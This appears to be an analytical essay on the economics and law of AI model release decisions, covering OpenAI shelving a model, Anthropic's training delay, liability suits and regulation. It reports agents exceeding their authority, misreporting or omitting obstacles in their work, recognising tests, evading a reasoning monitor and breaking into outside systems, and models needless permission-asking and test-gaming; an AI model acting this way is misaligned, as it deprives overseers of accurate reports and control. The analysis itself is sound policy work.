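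A made-up example shows how training an agent not to exceed its authority can conflict with training it not to ask permission needlessly. In it, an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0.4 for stopping to ask permission, which leaves the task partly done. An agent that exceeds its authority finishes the task, but the grader detects this a quarter of the time and subtracts 2. The agent then earns 0.5 on average, so training favours overstepping. If the grader detects overstepping half the time, the average drops to zero and asking becomes the better choice. But if this stricter grader also wrongly penalises a third of the actions the user did allow, an agent that goes ahead with permission earns only 0.33 on average, so it learns to ask needlessly. More accurate grading can fix both problems, while a bigger penalty alone reduces overstepping but increases needless asking.

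OpenAI could see the problem because it had tests for it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the earlier model, has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, including a test with a broken search tool. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch. The GPT-6.1 decision is the clearest sign so far that it sometimes keeps that promise.

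### How the prospect of retraining affects the decision

According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to find the root cause of GPT-6.1's problems and then do more reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour, starting from the same base model. Holding back a release is much less expensive when the company can keep the work that went into it.

Suppose that, for a year, a new model would earn a company $200 million a month more than its current model. There is a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the company $15 billion. Two months of further training would cost $50 million and, if it works, reduce that chance to 1%. The table shows the totals in millions of dollars.

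| Choice | Extra revenue | Training | Expected accident cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2,400 | 0 | 750 | 1,650 |
| Retrain successfully, then release | 2,000 | 50 | 150 | 1,800 |
| Retrain without success, then release | 2,000 | 50 | 750 | 1,200 |
| Abandon the model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that expects the retraining to work will wait. One that cannot fix the fault earns more by releasing the model than by abandoning it. Retraining earns 1,800 if it works and 1,200 if it fails, while releasing now earns 1,650, so retraining is worth trying if its chance of success is above 75%.

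The prospect of cheap safety retraining can therefore change the release decision. It raises W, the value of waiting, because the company expects to release the product late instead of losing it. This is one of the optimists' better arguments. But if the retraining fails, this company still earns more by releasing the model than by scrapping it. A short delay for retraining is much weaker evidence of restraint than continuing to hold a model back after retraining has failed.

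### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers got their upgrade about two to seven weeks late. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects, alongside a cheaper model called Sol. According to OpenAI, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had hoped to build its next models on GPT-6.1's base model, and GPT-6.2 probably uses that base, since it was released so soon afterwards.

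The safety results were mixed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's own summary, which compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra, released |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Better at complex tasks | Better, and cheaper to use |
| Behaviour as an agent | Worse at staying within its authority | Similar on most tests |
| Honesty about its work | Worse | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |

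The last row is awkward for OpenAI because dishonesty about its own work was one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1, and the model that replaced it had a fault of the same kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes this fault under the heading "Blocker Deception". It may well be milder than the one in GPT-6.1, since an agent that doesn't report a failed step is less alarming than one that lies about what it did, but press accounts of GPT-6.1 give no scores to compare. Still, OpenAI evidently doesn't require a new model to be as honest as the last one in every respect.

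GPT-6.2 also got worse in ways that customers are unlikely to notice. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past a monitor that reads its chain of reasoning. Mowshowitz considers this a serious problem, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test can get the same scores as its predecessor while being less safe. Users could also more easily talk GPT-6.2 out of its restrictions, which OpenAI partly corrected by changing what the model refuses. OpenAI published these faults and says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

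### Why OpenAI held the model back

The easiest explanation to rule out is that OpenAI held back because it had a comfortable lead. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear edge at the time with Claude Opus 5.5, so OpenAI was holding back while it was behind. Race models such as Armstrong's predict that a company that knows it is behind will cut corners instead. However, OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and gave customers a reason to stay.

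The day after the announcement, Sam Altman gave a plainer reason on CNBC. According to Mowshowitz, he called the decision not to release GPT-6.1 part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This explanation is credible, because OpenAI builds many candidate versions of a model and drops most of them. A business that gives an agent access to its files also has good reason to reject one that exceeds its authority and then misreports what it did. GPT-6.1 was not a poor product in every respect, but working faster would not make up for that behavior.

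If Altman is right, safety results did affect the commercial case for release, because the unsafe behaviour lowered R, the revenue the company could expect. This would be true even if no one at OpenAI cared about outsiders. But the same incentive would give the company little reason to fix faults that customers never see.

Political pressure was also high. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted* notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. On the day of the announcement, he asked a court to stop the company's development work until outsiders had approved its safeguards. An agent that tried to use outside services without permission would have looked much like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. On this explanation, courts and publicity had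 changed the company's incentive over the summer by raising L, its loss from an accident. Training determined only whether this model was safe enough to release, and the test results mattered because they showed that another accident was likely.

Pressure alone can't explain everything, because it was still there in November, when OpenAI released a model it rated as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. By then, the retraining had presumably made an embarrassing accident less likely.

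Some staff were surely worried about safety for its own sake. In the same week, OpenAI said it wants to justify future training runs with written arguments about the risks and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. It says a full "safety case" of this kind, like those used in aviation, is an aspiration for now. If concern about safety was the main reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the results gave better information to people who already cared, and their financial incentives need not have changed.

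The release of GPT-6.2 helps somewhat in telling these explanations apart. Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would be very troubled by a model that recognises tests and evades monitors, because those abilities weaken the other checks. An agent that oversteps its authority would matter more to someone worried mainly about customers and headlines. OpenAI reduced the overstepping to roughly its earlier level, but released the model although it recognised tests and evaded monitors more than before. That fits Altman's explanation and the political one better than pure concern, although a concerned company might have judged that extra monitoring would compensate.

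### Anthropic delays a model it has not built

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The essay also asks for federal legislation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

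Amodei's concern was with methods. A test result for this model can't have caused the delay, because the model didn't exist yet. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic decided that training the next generation requires better alignment and security than it had. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. Much of this is ordinary computer security. Safety training can't prevent theft, and a thief could remove most of its effects.

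The delay is also limited in scope. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic can still sell its current models and give them more post-training while pretraining is postponed. Another new rule affects research more directly. For the first 14 days after training a model, Anthropic won't use it for work on making models more capable.

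Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, six weeks of lost progress now equals about twelve weeks at last year's pace, though the real loss is less because the smaller projects continue.

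The financial cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks, but most of that revenue continues during the delay. If the next model would have raised sales by 20%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $1.5 billion, plus revenue from any customers who moved to a rival in the meantime. Anthropic would also keep paying for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December. Six weeks at that rate would cost more than $4 billion, though Anthropic could use the computers to serve customers or for other research.

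### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had explained its plans to investors a month earlier, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the document that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

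The prospectus also warned investors that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly. Lawyers put many warnings into such documents, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so these don't prove that Anthropic expected to release something unsafe.

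The accounts also show that Anthropic could afford to wait a few weeks. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of that to an accounting change in the value of notes as the company's worth rose. The business brought in more cash than it spent, and had about $131 billion on hand before the listing raised another $81 billion. A much longer pause would be harder to afford, because the company's spending commitments only make sense if sales keep growing very fast. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* puts those commitments at more than $500 billion, and Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion for computing alone.

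Anthropic delayed on its own anyway, and investors didn't seem to mind. The shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day of the announcement. One day's price can't show that the market rewards safety, especially since the shares had traded for less than two weeks and there had been recent reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But the rise makes it unlikely that shareholders saw the delay as a disaster.

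The company's other shareholders could not easily have prevented the delay. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares leaves the founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them stay. If the founders care about safety for its own sake, they can act on it at some cost to profit, which the managers of an ordinary listed company would find harder. The company can then delay a model even if its commercial incentives have not changed.

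### Whether a lead or a law explains the delay

A comfortable lead explains Anthropic's behavior better than OpenAI's. The February 2026 policy ties Anthropic's original commitments to having such a lead. In September, Mowshowitz had urged the company to hold back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or someone else caught up with Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's lead had probably shrunk by the time it announced its delay, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its upgrade on 17 November. Amodei himself described the gaps between companies as small. If a lead was nevertheless the reason for the delay, Anthropic's restraint will last only until a rival threatens that lead, much as in the release rule.

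Critics see a political motive. According to UA.News, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to write rules to hold back its competitors. A company that has just accepted a delay is in a better position to ask for a law that would impose delays on everyone. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge because regulatory capture tends to happen slowly and in private, while this argument is very public. Political and safety motives can also coexist, since someone who sincerely thinks the industry is moving too fast would want a law that binds competitors.

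In February, Kaplan argued that Anthropic would lose its credibility if it stopped training while others went ahead. By November, Amodei was citing a short pause to support his case for regulation. Both may be right, because a company can pause for six weeks and stay competitive, but a two-year pause would probably leave it too far behind to compete.

The poor-product explanation hardly applies here, because nobody has trained the model. For the same reason, training results cannot have changed the incentives as they may have for GPT-6.1. At most, experience with earlier models convinced Anthropic's leaders that their existing methods were not good enough for a stronger one.

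The delay was still in force in early December. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be better evidence of restraint than the first six weeks of delay, because the company would be giving up more of its lead each month while paying for computers it had ordered assuming rapid growth.

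## How liability and law put a price on unsafe releases

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model was voluntary. Courts and legislators can take away some of that freedom by attaching a cost to poor safety. Safety training may help them do this, because a company has a much weaker excuse for leaving out a safeguard once researchers have shown that it works and costs little.

### When a missing safeguard becomes a defect

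American judges have reasoned this way for almost a century. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but an appeals court held the owners of these two liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

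Many states now apply a similar idea to product design, called the "reasonable alternative design" test. A design is defective if the seller could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The court weighs the harm the alternative would prevent against its cost, including any loss of usefulness. Roughly, leaving out a safeguard is a defect if

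cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of an accident × harm from an accident

For the company from the release rule, three months of safety work would make a $2.4 billion accident four percentage points less likely, which prevents an expected $96 million of harm. Skipping the work would be reasonable if it made the model so much less useful that it cost $150 million. But if better training methods brought the cost down to $5 million, a model released without the work would be defective, and the company would owe compensation to the people it hurt.

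With a rival about to launch, releasing at once was worth $19 million more to the company than waiting. But the release is also expected to cause $100 million of harm to outsiders, so waiting becomes the better choice if the company expects to pay for more than 19% of that harm.

Training can raise L, the company's loss from an accident, only indirectly. In this example it does so through the court, because a cheap safeguard changes what the court considers reasonable.

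California, where families have filed many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, has a rule that is friendlier to plaintiffs. Under a 1978 decision of its supreme court, *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, plaintiffs can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or they can show that the design caused the injury, and then the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Plaintiffs don't strictly need to show a safer alternative design, but a convincing one helps a great deal.

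### The ChatGPT lawsuits

Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists lawsuits that link ChatGPT to several suicides, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a mass shooting at Florida State University and an alleged plot to poison a husband. In October 2026 the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more. One is from the parents of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. The other two are from people who say months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

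A wrongful death lawsuit later that month made the clearest attempt to prove that a safer design was feasible. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned the withdrawal without a doctor's approval and told her to keep it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains the legal theory. In OpenAI's Model Spec, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" but built it to protect publishers instead.

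The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but weaker evidence that the rule would have worked. A model may not follow a written rule, and copied text is probably easier to recognise than dangerous medical advice. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and refusing them all would also withhold a lot of useful information. The family has a better case for a narrow rule, such as never planning a withdrawal from prescription medicine without a doctor.

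The family could also point to GPT-5, a less flattering model that OpenAI was already selling alongside GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o the day after Wan died. A jury could see GPT-5 as the alternative design, but the family would still need to persuade jurors that GPT-5 would have answered her differently.

The Habib family's lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns safeguards other than safety training. The family says that OpenAI could have flagged dangerous conversations or restricted the user, and that ChatGPT had 23 days to warn his mother, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They want damages and an end to children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe. A large company can absorb damages for one death fairly easily, but losing a whole group of users would hurt it more.

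OpenAI denied responsibility for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, and blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Unforeseeable use will be harder to argue in newer cases, since OpenAI has itself estimated how many of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are speech or a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to make when the alleged defect is what the model said.

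The claims remain unproven, and as of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective. The Wan case is now part of a group of coordinated claims over GPT-4o in California, and OpenAI had not answered it in court when the family's allegations became public. For now, the suits affect OpenAI's decisions mainly through legal fees, publicity and the fear of losing.

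Liability can also discourage a company from looking for improvements, or at least from writing them down, if a better model becomes evidence against the last one. California bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid this problem, but since 1974 its courts have allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. The danger is smaller when outsiders do the research, because a company can't easily claim it didn't know about a published method.

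### Fines, audits and the power to block

Liability usually requires an injury, but a regulator can penalise a missing safeguard before anyone gets hurt. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the Act's rules up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

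The 3% sounds large, but 3% of 365 days is about 11 days of revenue. For AI companies it is often less, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. If a company's sales have tripled since then, the largest possible fine is worth less than four days of its current revenue. (The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million.)

Blocking a model can cost a company more than the maximum fine. If a new model would raise revenue by 20%, each month of delay costs about 1.7% of annual revenue (a twelfth of 20%), so a worldwide block costs more than the fine in less than two months. A European block affects only European sales, which are a quarter of the total in the last column.

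| Extra revenue from the new model | Worldwide delay that costs as much as the maximum fine | Same, if the block covers only Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 months | 14.4 months |
| 20% | 1.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 50% | 0.7 months | 2.9 months |

The Commission can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For many companies the fine may still be the bigger threat in Europe, since it is based on worldwide sales. But an American power to block a release would probably outweigh any fine of this size. The table leaves out customers who move to a rival, so it understates the cost of a block. It also assumes the penalty is certain. A company that sees a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine will treat it as less than three days' revenue.

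A block also has the advantage that the company can't choose to pay and carry on. If a dangerous model were worth far more than 3% of turnover, a fine would become one more cost of launching it. But a block depends on the regulator's willingness to impose it, and officials may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people rely on. The Commission has had its powers for four months, which is too short a time to tell how willing it will be to use them.

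Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit costs a large developer little and doesn't by itself stop a release. The audit could matter more in court, because a company could hardly claim ignorance of a missing safeguard if its auditor had warned about it in writing.

### A promise and a proposed law

The federal government has taken a softer approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: controls on their models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

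Unlike many product rules, the accord covers training as well as deployment. But it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can pick its own auditor and faces no penalty for ignoring the results. So the accord hardly changes the release rule, except that a plaintiff might use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

Dario Amodei signed it, and in November asked for much more. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that voluntary rules fail if even one company backs out, because one is enough to endanger the public. He thinks good examples spread, but not that this is sufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those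 companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

His proposals for federal law, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier, have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks before they release a model, and also before they train it or use it internally. They would have to report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
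- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- A regulator could block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that authorities would need clear procedures for blocking a model that posed unacceptable risks. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

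A lot depends on where the regulator sets the thresholds. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. GPT-4o would probably have stayed on the market under such a rule, because nobody could have shown in advance that it would do that much harm. Cases like Wan's would then be left to liability law.

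Liability alone can't put a full price on the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion causes $2 trillion of damage, its victims recover at most 5% of their losses. A disaster might also leave few people able to sue. These limits are the best economic argument for Amodei's suggestion to combine liability with a power to block releases.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

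Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, objects that only large companies can afford "armies of lawyers", so they would write the rules and shut everyone else out (relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). Fixed costs do fall harder on small companies. If testing and audits cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $60 billion and half at one that earns $100 million.

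Amodei's rules, however, would apply only near the frontier, where companies already spend enormous sums on computing. A video start-up that builds on someone else's model would probably be exempt. The audits would hurt a new company trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI. The waiting period would instead hold back whichever company has just pulled ahead, giving its rivals two or three months to catch up. So the charge of protectionism is fair for the audits but rather weak for the waiting period.

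Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. An administration with the power to block a model could use that power against a company it disliked. This risk is more than theoretical, because in the Pentagon dispute a federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Clear procedures and court appeals would reduce the risk but also slow urgent decisions.

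Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want stricter rules and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Congress has passed neither approach. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) says the White House may respond coldly.

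### Testing a finished product

Under most safety law, a company builds a product, tests it, then sells it or sends it back for more work. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, gives two reasons why this process would fail for advanced AI.

His first reason is that nobody can yet reliably tell from tests how an AI will behave afterwards. He describes a researcher who simulated evolution and wanted to stop his organisms from reproducing faster. The researcher tested each mutant in isolation and removed the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. His second reason is that an AI can do damage during development, before there is a finished product to test.

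Events have supported both points. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and several companies' agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 while still in testing or training.

The usual reply is that rules can apply before a product is finished. Amodei's proposals cover the start of training and internal use, and a regulator could require secure test environments, limits on internet access and monitoring of agents. This answers the second point well, and inspectors can check such precautions without knowing what the model would do if it escaped. Korzekwa himself thinks product rules may be useful alongside other measures.

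It doesn't answer the first point. A risk assessment before training is a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet, and later tests have the same weakness regardless of when they take place. Amodei accepts that powerful models may evade assessment, and he wants to use some of the time gained by slowing down to improve the tests (NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*).

### What a legal standard would reward

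If a law penalises companies for failing a test, they will train their models to pass it, which is fine when passing requires real safety. Suppose a regulator blocks any agent that oversteps its authority in more than 2% of tests. One company's agent oversteps 5% of the time in real use, but it recognises when it is being tested in four out of five tests and never oversteps in those, so it scores 1% and passes. Another company's agent oversteps 3% of the time in real use and never recognises a test, so it scores 3% and the regulator blocks it, even though it is safer than the first.

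Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and pollute less while it was running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during normal driving. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests even if nobody at its developer intended it.

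Written reports are even easier to manipulate. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to word the requirement to stop an unwilling company from gaming it. He says that Anthropic already files one safety document for a California law and keeps another "for real". Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

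Lawsuits are harder to game in this way because they start from what happened to a real person. If passing the official tests doesn't protect a company from liability, it has a reason to care about the other 4% of failures in the example above, at least when victims can trace the harm to the model and the company can pay. Public incident reports would help for the same reason the exhaust measurements did. Neither lawsuits nor incident reports are much use against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For those, a regulator has to rely on tests and what the company reveals.

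Embedded evaluators could see more than test scores, such as which results a company left out of its report and which staff had objected to a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let such evaluators in. Mowshowitz says both companies are doing good things with these evaluators but don't yet give them an employee's full access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.
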